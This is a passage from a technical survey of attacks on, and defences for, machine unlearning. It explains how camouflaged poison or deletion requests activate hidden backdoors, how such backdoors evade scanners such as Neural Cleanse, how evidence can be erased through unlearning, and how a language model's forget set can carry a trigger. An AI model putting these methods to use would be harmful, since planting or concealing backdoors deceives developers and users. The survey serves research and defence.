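*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the Newton step to whole networks by treating the loss as convex near the current weights. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the method adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to keep the update stable. The field overview *SoK* (2026) lists this approach alongside noisy fine-tuning, which has no error trigger for an attacker to exploit.

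Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, first shrink the model's parameters if their overall length exceeds $C_0$. They then take $T$ training steps on the remaining data, limit each gradient to length $C_1$, and add random noise at every step. In the version without regularisation, the noise has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\eta T)^2,$$

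where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The developer sets all these values in advance, so a poisoned record cannot increase the number of noisy steps or force a retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data then restores accuracy.

Deletion with this method already takes much of the computation that retraining would, so an attacker has less of a saving to eliminate. Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters. Deletion took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. With features from a pretrained network, the saving was 10% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

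The noise can also sharply reduce accuracy in larger networks. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps did not restore it.

They argue that a method of this kind cannot guarantee both good accuracy and deletion that is much faster than retraining. The method's guarantee covers every possible starting point, so deletion must give similar results from a trained model and from a random one. At $\varepsilon = 1$, if deletion produces a bad model 10% of the time from the trained model, it can do so at most about 27% of the time from random parameters. If deletion were both accurate and much faster than retraining, developers could run it on random parameters to train a new model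 in less time than training is supposed to need.

Dolgova and Stich get better accuracy by adding noise to one part of the network at a time and by replacing $C_0$ with half of $\Delta$, a high-probability limit on the distance between the original model and a retrained one. For each part, the number of noisy steps at the lowest permissible noise level becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln\left(1 - \lambda\Delta/2C_1\right)}{\ln(1 - \eta\lambda)}.$$

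This could bring back a form of the original weakness, because poison can increase the distance between the two models. If $\lambda\Delta/2C_1$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the developer would need 6.6 times as many noisy steps and about four times the noise variance. Dolgova and Stich tested deletions of random records and whole classes, so the size of this effect under attack is unknown. Developers also have to estimate $\Delta$, and the guarantee fails if poison moves the model further than they estimated.

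*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also drops worst-case settings, matching the noise to the record being deleted. Deleting an influential poisoned record could then reduce the model's accuracy instead of taking the developer more time. For models trained with noise, the full guarantee so far covers only ridge regression, a regularised form of linear regression.

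## Poison that stays hidden until other data are deleted

An attacker who can have their own records deleted can use the deletion to activate poison that the developer unknowingly trained on. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this for targeted poisoning in *Hidden Poison*, and others have since adapted it to backdoors.

### Four steps

1. The attacker adds two small groups of images to the training data. The poison would make a model misclassify one chosen photograph. The camouflage examples cancel the poison.
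2. The developer trains on everything. The model classifies the photograph correctly and passes its tests.
3. The attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage.
4. The developer retrains on the clean data and the poison, and the new model misclassifies the photograph.

Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that uses a classifier to block inappropriate images. An attacker wants the classifier to allow a damaging picture of a politician, but not until just before an election, so they time the deletion request for then.

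The attack works even when unlearning is perfect. The developer first trains on $D \cup P \cup C$, where $D$ is the clean data, $P$ the poison and $C$ the camouflage. Perfect unlearning of $C$ then produces a model trained on $D \cup P$, which is the model the attacker wants. A proof that an unlearning method matches retraining therefore gives no protection against this attack.

### How a copy with the opposite label cancels poison

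The cancellation is easiest to see in a classifier with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the score that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives image $x$, and suppose the training loss is linear:

$$\ell = -y\,f(x,\theta)$$

For each poisoned example $(x, y)$, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label, $(x, -y)$. Together they contribute

$$-y\,f(x,\theta) + y\,f(x,\theta) = 0.$$

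If the image has a score of 0.7 and the poison's label is $+1$, the two losses are $-0.7$ and $0.7$. They sum to zero for any parameters, so training on the clean data plus both copies is the same as training on the clean data alone. Deleting the second copy restores the full effect of the first.

Di and colleagues tested this on a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f)$. As long as the score $f$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the two copies' losses add up to $(1-f) + (1+f) = 2$, a constant that has no effect on training. Outside that range, the copies don't fully cancel. At a score of 2, for example, the losses add up to 3.

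The tests used CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, animals and machines. The attacker added 100 poisoned images and 100 relabelled copies, each 0.2% of the training set. When each colour value in a poisoned image could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the whole attack worked in 5 of 10 trials, meaning that the model classified the target correctly before the copies were deleted and wrongly afterwards. With a limit of 16, the poison worked in all 10 trials, but the copies hid it in only 4.

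Relabelled copies are as easy for a developer to find as the mislabelled copies in membership attacks. The exact cancellation also requires two classes and a linear loss, so attacks on neural networks need another method.

### Gradient matching

Suppose the target $x^*$ is a photograph of a deer, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a bird. Training on the deer photograph with the label "bird" would change the parameters in a direction set by the gradient of the loss. The attacker slightly alters photographs of birds, still labelled "bird", so that training on them changes the parameters in the same direction.

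Let $g^*$ be the gradient for the deer with the wrong label, and let $g_P$ be the sum of the gradients for the poisoned birds. The attacker adjusts the birds' pixels to minimise

$$1 - \frac{\langle g^*, g_P \rangle}{\|g^*\|\,\|g_P\|}.$$

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the model had only two parameters and $g^*$ were $(3, 4)$, a poison gradient of $(6, 8)$ would give a perfect value of 0. A gradient of $(4, 3)$ would give 0.04, and one of $(-4, 3)$, at right angles to $g^*$, would give 1. When the value is close to 0, each training step that fits the poisoned birds also makes the model more likely to classify the deer as a bird.

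The attacker makes the camouflage the same way, using altered photographs of deer and the target's correct label. These images move the model back towards classifying the target as "deer". Every planted image keeps a label that looks right to a person, and no colour value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The match is only approximate because the parameters change throughout training, while the attacker computes the gradients for a single trained model at each stage. The attacker uses a model trained on clean data to make the poison, and a model trained on clean data and poison to make the camouflage. The attacker therefore needs the developer's training data or some other way to obtain gradients. The main experiments also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, although poison made for one network sometimes worked on another.

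### Success before and after deletion

Di and colleagues added 300 poisoned images and 300 camouflage images (0.6% each) to CIFAR-10 and attacked each of six networks five times. An attack succeeded only if the network classified the target correctly before the camouflage images were deleted and incorrectly afterward.

| Network | Target wrong after deletion | Also right before deletion |
|---|---|---|
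| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The attack worked in 14 of the 30 attempts. In most of the failures, the camouflage did not hide the poison, so a developer who happened to test the photograph would see the error before release. Di and colleagues point out that an attacker can rehearse the attack privately and submit only a version that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one works. But rehearsal helps only if a version that works in private is also likely to work in the developer's own training run.

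The number of camouflage images also has to roughly match the number of poisoned images. On ResNet-18 with 500 poisoned images (1%), 500 camouflage images (1%) hid the poison in 80% of the cases where the poison worked, and 250 (0.5%) hid it in 40%. With 750 poisoned images (1.5%) and 500 camouflage images, the rate fell to 20%. Each percentage comes from only six trials, so only the general pattern is reliable.

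The attacker had to alter a much larger share of the data when the images were larger. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 9,000 training images each, the attacker altered about 600 images for the poison and 600 for the camouflage, or 13% of the dataset. The poison worked in 25% to 50% of trials, and the camouflage hid it in at least half of those. Accuracy on other images varied by up to 7 percentage points, enough for a developer to notice.

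Di and colleagues also tested Amnesiac Unlearning, an approximate method. The developer records how each batch changes the parameters during training, subtracts the changes from batches that contained deleted images, and then briefly trains on the remaining data. With 500 camouflage images (1%) and either 250 or 500 poisoned ones (0.5% or 1%), the attack succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. But the models' accuracy was 72% to 77%, compared with 91% for a clean model, so this is weak evidence that the attack would go unnoticed in practice.

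### Backdoors that wait for a deletion

Camouflaging a backdoor is harder in one respect, because the camouflage has to suppress the trigger's effect on every image instead of correcting the model's answer on one. The attacker can do this by adding the trigger to some correctly labelled images as well as to images with the attacker's label. The model then gets conflicting evidence about whether the trigger predicts the attacker's label. Deleting the correctly labelled images that have the trigger removes the conflict.

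*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes an early version of the attack, in which the backdoor gradually grows stronger as the attacker submits a series of deletion requests. Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, made the camouflage more efficient. Their attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses it to estimate how small changes to each camouflage image would affect the backdoor, and chooses the changes that suppress the backdoor most. This requires no access to the developer's model.

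On CIFAR-10, 200 camouflage images (0.4%) were enough to hide a backdoor planted with 400 to 600 poison images (0.8% to 1.2%). The trigger worked on 22% of test images before the camouflage images were deleted and on 100% after full retraining without them. Two approximate unlearning methods, PUMA and GBU, raised the trigger's success rate to 80% and 84%. Accuracy stayed at about 93% with retraining and fell to about 90% with the approximate methods. With the older camouflage, the trigger worked 37% of the time before deletion, and PUMA raised that to only 50%.

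Huang and colleagues also studied models that keep training on new data and so forget a backdoor over time. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% about 20 epochs after the attacker stopped supplying poison. When the attacker had the camouflage deleted at around that point, the success rate rose to a new peak and stayed above 50% for about 80 epochs.

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) does without the substitute model and the extra data. Its camouflage consists of correctly labeled images with the trigger and a little random noise added, so someone who can only contribute images could make it. But it takes many more images. To hide a small patch trigger in CIFAR-10, the attack used 500 poisoned images (1%) and 2,500 camouflage images (5%). The trigger's success rate was 17.7% before deletion and over 97% afterward.

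The main tests used five camouflage images for each poisoned one, so some of the attacks need an unrealistic number of images. One of the four triggers, a slight warping of the image, required poison equal to 10% of the clean data and therefore camouflage equal to 50%. Few outsiders could add 25,000 camouflage images to a collection of 50,000 and then have them all deleted without attracting attention. Averaged over the four triggers, the attack's success rate on four datasets was between 7% and 18% before the camouflage was deleted and between 94% and 99% afterward.

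A reviewer can still catch many of these backdoors by checking labels, because the poison, unlike the camouflage, is often mislabeled. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who must keep the correct label on every planted image and may request deletion only of records they submitted. One network generates triggers for images from the target class, and another generates camouflage from images of other classes. The attacker trains the two together while simulating both the developer's training and the later deletion, so that the backdoor stays weak until the camouflage is deleted. Zhao and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their trigger worked less often before deletion and more often after it than those of the attacks they compared it with.

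They describe earlier methods as generally dependent on wrong labels, which is not quite fair because Huang and colleagues also hid two existing clean-label backdoors. The success rate of one of these, a faint striped pattern, rose from 8.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 after retraining. The newer method's main contribution is to design the trigger and the camouflage for each other.

### Harmful requests that delete only clean records

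Some attackers plant no poison during training and act only in the deletion step, so the unlearning survey by Liu and colleagues calls these direct attacks. In some of them, the attacker slightly alters the records named in the deletion request. A developer can block this kind of attack by checking that each record matches a stored training example.

That check would not stop the attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*. Their attacker contributes ordinary images and later asks for some of them back. It takes advantage of fast unlearning methods such as this one, which changes the parameters in a single step:

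$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \mu \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget set}} \nabla \ell(f(x;\theta), y)$$

The step increases the model's loss on the deleted images, and $\mu$ sets the size of the step. Since every deleted image changes the parameters by a predictable amount, the attacker can search for a group of images that creates a weakness when they are deleted together. The search also produces the trigger, a faint pattern that exploits the weakness.

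On CIFAR-10, an attacker who had contributed 10% of the training data (5,000 images) requested deletion of about 1,050 images (2.1%). The trigger then worked 72% of the time, and accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. When an attacker who had contributed half the data had about 2,050 images (4.1%) deleted, the trigger worked 92% of the time, but accuracy fell to 79%. With two other approximate unlearning methods, the trigger's success rate ranged from 58% to 86%.

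The comparison behind these results is weak. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with random deletions combined with a random trigger, which worked about 2% of the time. Computed patterns can sometimes fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and the paper does not report how often their pattern worked before the deletion. Some of the attack's success may therefore have come from the pattern alone.

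Unlike camouflaged poisoning, this attack would probably fail under exact retraining, because retraining without 2% of the clean images should produce another ordinary model. The researchers tried the attack without poison only on approximate methods. It became stronger when they increased $\mu$, which suggests that it exploits the crude update more than the absence of the deleted images. With camouflaged poison, exact retraining restored the backdoor most fully in Huang and colleagues' tests.

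A second version by Liu and colleagues combines the two approaches. The attacker plants a weak backdoor using correctly labeled images, then strengthens it by deleting other images they contributed. With 500 poisoned images (1%), the trigger worked 37% of the time before any deletion. Deletions raised this to 58% for an attacker who had contributed 10% of the data and to 86% for one who had contributed half, though in the latter case accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Because the backdoor already works 37% of the time before deletion, a developer might find it before release.

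*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that spreads a weak initial signal more thinly, across several classes, and amplifies it by deleting clean images. The forget set contains no poisoned images, so inspecting it reveals little. According to Zhao and colleagues, however, the attack deletes clean counterparts of the poisoned images without requiring the attacker to have contributed them. A service that accepts deletion requests only from the original contributor could refuse a request for images the attacker did not contribute.

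The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The networks and triggers differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Images deleted | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no poison | None | About 1,050 (2.1%) | Not reported | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues, weak backdoor | 500 (1%) | About 800 (1.6%) | 37% | 58% |
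| Huang and colleagues, retraining | 400 to 600 (0.8% to 1.2%) | 200 (0.4%) | 22% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, PUMA | 400 to 600 (0.8% to 1.2%) | 200 (0.4%) | 22% | 80% |
| Alam and colleagues, patch trigger | 500 (1%) | 2,500 (5%) | 18% | Over 97% |

### Federated training, erased backdoors and language models

*BadFU* (2025) describes a malicious participant in federated learning who trains on both backdoor and camouflage examples and later asks the server to delete the camouflage examples. The server never sees the images, so it can judge the request only from the model updates.

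An attacker can also use deletion to remove evidence of an attack. A backdoor normally stays in the model, where an investigator may find it long after the attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a revocable backdoor, which the attacker uses and then removes through unlearning. An investigator who examines only the current model might find nothing, so a developer would need to keep earlier versions and a record of deletion requests to reconstruct what happened. Unusually, the attacker needs the unlearning method to remove the poison thoroughly.

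With language models, the attacker can poison the deletion step. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) adds examples containing a trigger to the forget set. In standard tests, the model then appears to have forgotten the material, but it recovers the forgotten behaviour when a prompt contains the trigger. The trigger works near the start of the text, where the first few tokens receive much of the model's attention, but fails in the middle or at the end.

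### What the attacker needs in practice

The researchers ran all the main experiments on their own models, so the threat to real services depends on how those services handle deletion. The first requirement is that the developer changes the trained model when someone requests deletion. Di and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator and a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission as signs that the law may require this. Huang and colleagues point to deletion tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta, but a tool can erase a user's records without updating any model. In that case the poison takes effect only when the developer trains the next version without the camouflage, and the developer can test that version before releasing it.

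The attacker must also be able to delete the camouflage and leave the poison. A service that removes everything from an account would delete both, unless the attacker submitted them from separate accounts. Owning the records to be deleted is a bigger obstacle for attacks that delete clean records. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker contributed at least 10% of the training data, which gives a large pool to choose from, while Huang and colleagues' attacker needs only a few hundred images.

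An attacker controls the timing less precisely than the election example suggests, because the developer decides when to process a deletion request. Other people's requests do not seem to interfere much, though. Liu and colleagues' attack without poison still worked about 75% of the time when 60% of the deleted images came from ordinary users. Camouflaged poison may also work if the developer collects only some of the attacker's data. In one set of five trials, Di and colleagues randomly removed 30% of both the poison and the camouflage, and the attack still succeeded in four.

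### Checking the requests and the updated model

These attacks are designed to pass inspection of the model before its release. Neural Cleanse, a common scanner, searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign many images to one class. It found the ordinary patch backdoor in all four of Huang and colleagues' datasets but missed the camouflaged version in every one. Alam and colleagues' camouflage also evaded Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. However, all three detected the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 when there was only one camouflage image for each poisoned image.

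Repairing the model before release does not help much either. Retraining after a deletion starts from the poisoned data, so it undoes the repair. Approximate unlearning keeps the repaired parameters, but in Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it still raised the attack's success rate from at most 15% to between 71% and 88%.

A developer could instead screen the deletion requests. The 2023 paper on gradual activation proposed two tests for this and reported that they detected camouflage. Huang and colleagues then tried them on their own attack. One test measures the model's uncertainty about each image submitted for deletion. When set to reject 10% of clean images, it reduced the backdoor's success after retraining on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 73%, compared with 42% for the older attack.

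The other test applies to models made of several parts, each trained on a separate share of the data. It measures how much the parts disagree about an image. With three parts, the test cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1.7% on a set of traffic signs, but the rate on CIFAR-10 was still 92%. With five parts, the rate on traffic signs was 55%.

The developer can instead check the updated model, honouring every deletion request and withholding the new version if it fails. By then the camouflage is gone, and scanners could detect Huang and colleagues' patch backdoor. Fine-tuning reduced its success from 100% to 10%. But an attacker can choose a trigger that is harder to find. With the more advanced Narcissus trigger, the backdoor evaded the scanners and still worked 84% to 90% of the time after retraining and repair, or 51% to 55% after approximate unlearning and repair.

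Checking the deleted images may take less work. Alam and colleagues suggested examining them along with the model's outputs, but did not try it. In their attack, every camouflage image contains the trigger, so the updated model should start assigning most of the deleted images to a single class. Ordinary deleted photographs would mostly keep their correct labels. The developer would have to keep the images until the check was finished.

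Neither approach would work well against the original attack by Di and colleagues. It has no trigger to find, the camouflage images look like normal members of their class, and the model's prediction changes for only one photograph. A developer who does not know which photograph to test has to stop the poison itself. Di and colleagues acknowledge that later defences against gradient matching may do this, but the developer would need to apply such a defence every time they retrain the model, including after a routine deletion.

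Huang and colleagues consider it impractically slow to scan or repair a model after every deletion request. One check could cover a batch of several hundred deletions, but batching would delay them.

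## Why unlearning often fails to remove poison

A developer who discovers poisoned examples only after training a model on them can try to repair the model quickly by naming those examples as the forget set for a fast machine unlearning method. In practice, these methods often leave much of the poison's effect in place. Deleting the poison should only help, unlike deleting camouflage examples, which activates hidden poison.

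### Eight methods with a tenth of the computation

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight approximate unlearning methods could remove poison under favourable conditions. The methods had a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

The simplest method, gradient descent, continues ordinary training on the remaining data. A noisy version adds a little randomness to each step. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, and NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the rest. EUk resets and retrains only the last three layers of the network, while CFk trains those layers further without resetting them. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the remaining data and differ from them on the forget set. Selective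 Synaptic Dampening (SSD) uses no training and instead shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole.

The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned for 10 epochs to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The image poison included gradient matching, an attack that makes a model misclassify one photograph and that Di and colleagues had hidden with camouflage. For GPT-2, the researchers planted a backdoor with the trigger "Disney" by changing the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word (1.4% of the training set).

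They also used an attack that lowers accuracy on all images. It finds a set of bad parameters, then alters training images so that training settles on parameters close to them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 epochs of unlearning.

| Method | 750 poisoned images (1.5%) | 1,250 poisoned images (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Gradient descent | 87.7% | 86.7% |
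| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CFk | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| EUk | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Gradient descent came close to full retraining, while both last-layer methods made the damage worse. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures, SCRUB recovered between half and three-quarters of the lost accuracy, although they describe it as a complete failure against this attack.

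The targeted poison and the backdoor were harder to remove. Gradient descent kept the models accurate but usually left these attacks working. Gradient ascent partly removed the targeted poison from the image model, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. No method matched retraining on every kind of poison, and methods that worked on images did not necessarily work on text.

### Measuring what the model still remembers

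An attack on one photograph is an awkward test of unlearning, because it often fails in the first place. Gradient matching worked on only about 30% of the photographs that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. They therefore designed a harmless poison whose trace they could measure directly:

1. Choose some training images at random, add different random noise to each, and keep a record of the noise. The labels stay the same.
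2. Train the model on the noisy images and the rest of the data.
3. For each original, noise-free image, compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest.
4. Compare the gradient with the recorded noise $\xi$, whose standard deviation is $s$:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{s\,\|g\|}$$

5. Run the unlearning method and compute the scores again.

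If the noise had no influence on the model, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model trained on the noisy images tends to have a lower loss in the direction of the noise, so the gradient points slightly away from the noise and the average score is negative. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the noise is $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $s = 0.5$. A gradient of $(4, 3)$ is at right angles to the noise and scores 0, while a gradient of $(-3, 4)$ points directly away from it and scores −1.

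With 750 noisy images in CIFAR-10 (1.5%), the average score was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy gradient descent, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. The average of 750 unrelated scores would usually fall within 0.07 of zero. But the trace in any one image is faint. By Pawelczyk and colleagues' formula, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused noise patterns would identify about 2.4% of the used ones before unlearning and 1.8% after it.

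For text, the noise was added to the word embeddings. Some unlearning methods removed much of the trace from GPT-2, but noisy gradient descent also lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

Creating the noise for this test took about half a minute for the image model, compared with half an hour for the targeted poison and a week for the attack on overall accuracy. The test requires access to the model's gradients, and someone must plant the noise before training. Because this poison has no harmful effect, a remaining trace shows that deletion was incomplete, but not that the model will misbehave.

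### Why a membership test can miss the poison

Researchers often check unlearning by running a membership test on the forget set. If the test can't distinguish deleted examples from examples the model never saw, they conclude that unlearning worked. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard test that applies one threshold to the loss, even though the noise scores showed that the models still depended on the deleted data.

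One reason is that the standard test is much weaker than the likelihood-ratio test. More basically, a membership test measures the model's behaviour on the deleted examples, while poison is meant to change its behaviour on other inputs. In the earlier example, altered photographs of birds make a model classify a deer as a bird. An unlearning method could raise the loss on the bird photographs until they looked like non-members and still leave the deer misclassified.

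Accuracy on the forget set is no better a guide. A properly retrained model would still classify most of the altered birds correctly, because they look like birds. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) measured this effect with 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images that were especially easy for the original model. A model retrained without them still classified 93.1% of them correctly. Some methods also scored well on membership tests because they had ruined the model's performance on everything.

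*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning" for language models, argues that poison is an especially informative test because it shows whether the influence of the training data is gone, not only whether the model avoids reproducing particular examples.

### Why training on clean data may not undo the damage

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that unlearning methods may not change the model's parameters enough. In a simple classifier built on ResNet-18 features, removing poison required a much larger parameter change than removing the same number of random clean examples. A method limited to a tenth of the original training computation may not be able to make a change that large.

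The other is direction. Consider a linear model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the second feature is zero in every clean example and nonzero only in the poison. Training on the poison changes $w_2$. The gradient of a squared loss on a clean example is

$$2\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)\,(x_1, x_2),$$

and its second part is zero because $x_2 = 0$. No amount of further training on clean data will change $w_2$, whereas retraining from a starting value of zero would leave it at zero. The researchers found a similar pattern in a linear regression, where the change needed to remove the poison was nearly at right angles to the updates from clean data.

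By this account, an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples, as gradient ascent does. But the experiments behind both explanations used models with a single best solution, so they give only indirect evidence about deep networks.

### Poison that is easier to remove

*MUBox* reports more favourable results when the developer has found all the poison. Its main tests used 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (10%). One attack swapped labels between pairs of classes, and the other added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to the images and relabelled them all as a single class.

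Most methods removed the patch backdoor and kept the model accurate. The exceptions included NIU; FCS, which left an attack success rate of 35%; and L-CODEC, whose repaired model assigned almost every image to the attacker's class. However, FCS and NIU were among the best methods against swapped labels when 2,500 labels (5%) were wrong. Several methods restored accuracy on the affected classes, but their repaired models still gave the poisoned images the wrong labels.

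The patch is probably easier to remove because every image in the forget set contains both the trigger and the wrong label. Raising the loss on those images directly weakens the link between trigger and label. In gradient matching, no training image contains the target photograph, and all the labels look correct. A developer therefore has more reason to try unlearning after finding mislabelled images with a visible patch than after finding clean-label poison.

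### When the developer finds only part of the poison

All of these tests assume that the developer has a complete list of the poison, which is unlikely for a large web dataset. A developer might instead inspect a random sample and find some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model from such a sample. Retraining on the remaining data is no longer the ideal to imitate, because those data still contain poison.

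They planted a patch backdoor by poisoning 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1%), then gave each unlearning method only some of those images to remove. Retraining without the identified images didn't help until they made up at least 80% of the poisoned set. At 70%, for example, 150 poisoned images (0.3% of the training data) would remain, enough to plant the backdoor again. Faster methods that train on the remaining data had the same problem.

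SSD disabled the backdoor when the developer knew of only 50 of the 500 images. For each weight $\theta_i$, it estimates an importance $F_i$, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that weight. If the weight's importance for the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance for all the training data, SSD replaces it with

$$\theta_i \times \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i^{\text{train}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\, 1\right).$$

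With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 800 times as important for the known poison as for the training data on average shrinks to 1/800 of its value. The undiscovered poison does not prevent this, because it makes up too little of the training data to affect the average much.

SSD works only if a few weights carry the unwanted behaviour. For the patch backdoor, some importance ratios reached about 800. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs (10% of CIFAR-10), the highest ratio was below 200 and SSD had no effect. Even against the patch backdoor, SSD lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

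*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) attributes much of this accuracy loss to errors in estimating importance. If SSD wrongly estimates that a weight has almost no importance for the training data, the ratio becomes very large and SSD shrinks a weight the model needs. The paper's version of SSD uses an importance measure that produces fewer extreme values. It also chooses its settings by measuring how far accuracy on the known poison falls, then dampens the weights somewhat more to allow for undiscovered poison.

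They poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images (0.2%, 1% or 2%) in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied how many of these the developer knew about, from one to all. On average, their method corrected 93.7% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average accuracy loss fell from 5.7 to 1.4 percentage points. The poison was a patch backdoor, the kind that SSD already worked on.

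### Tracing poison from one wrong answer

Sometimes a developer knows only that the model has misclassified a particular image. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses that image to search for the training examples responsible. It starts with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. These estimates alone did not identify poison well, so the method measures how the estimates change.

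The method alters the misclassified image, for example by blurring or rotating it, gives it a random label, and then recomputes every training example's influence. This breaks the connection to the poison, so the influence of poisoned examples falls consistently, while the influence of clean examples shows no clear pattern. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the training examples whose influence falls sharply nearly every time. The developer then retrains without them.

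The researchers tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a patch trigger, a trigger that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and gradient matching. They poisoned 500 images (1%) in CIFAR-10 and 125 (0.25%) in CIFAR-100, except for the patch attack on CIFAR-100, which needed 350 (0.7%). Their method reduced the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while the best competing detectors did so in three.

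The detection method also discards many clean images. To catch all 500 images with the faint pattern in CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,800. For gradient matching, it flagged about 2,900 images but found only about 97 of the 500 poisoned ones. Removing those 97 along with the false alarms still reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero, whereas removing the other 403 had no effect. A few of the poisoned images evidently caused nearly all of the attack's success, so the share of poison a developer finds can matter less than which images they find. Stopping the faint-pattern attack, however, required removing nearly every poisoned image.

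Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than starting from a wrong answer. In CIFAR-10, it left gradient matching fully effective.

Li and colleagues also found that further training the whole network on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues, however, found that the same approach did not remove gradient-matching poison even when they knew every poisoned image. The two studies used different training settings, which may explain the conflict. SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but reduced accuracy much more, because they also targeted the many clean images flagged by mistake.

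### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

If a defender knows the trigger, they can make new poisoned examples and don't need to find the originals. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, do this by briefly making the backdoor stronger. They fine-tune a backdoored model with parameters $\theta_b$ on examples that contain the trigger and the attacker's label, which gives new parameters $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference between the two is a task vector, a direction in parameter space that represents the backdoor. They then move the original model in the opposite direction:

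$$\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \theta_{\text{clean}} = \theta_b - \alpha\hat\tau$$

If the extra training raises one weight from 0.8 to 0.9 and $\alpha = 3$, the repaired weight is 0.5. The method, called TBAR, works only if the backdoor and the model's normal abilities depend on largely separate directions. The researchers measured this in CLIP and found that they mostly did.

The table shows attack success rates for a large CLIP model. CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs, while TBAR and gradient ascent with the known trigger used 1,500 triggered ones.

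| Repair | Patch | Overlaid noise | Warped image | BadCLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 75% |
| CleanCLIP | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 69% to 71% |
| Gradient ascent, known trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73% to 74% |
| TBAR, known trigger | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 73% to 74% |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 49.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% | Not possible | 74% to 75% |
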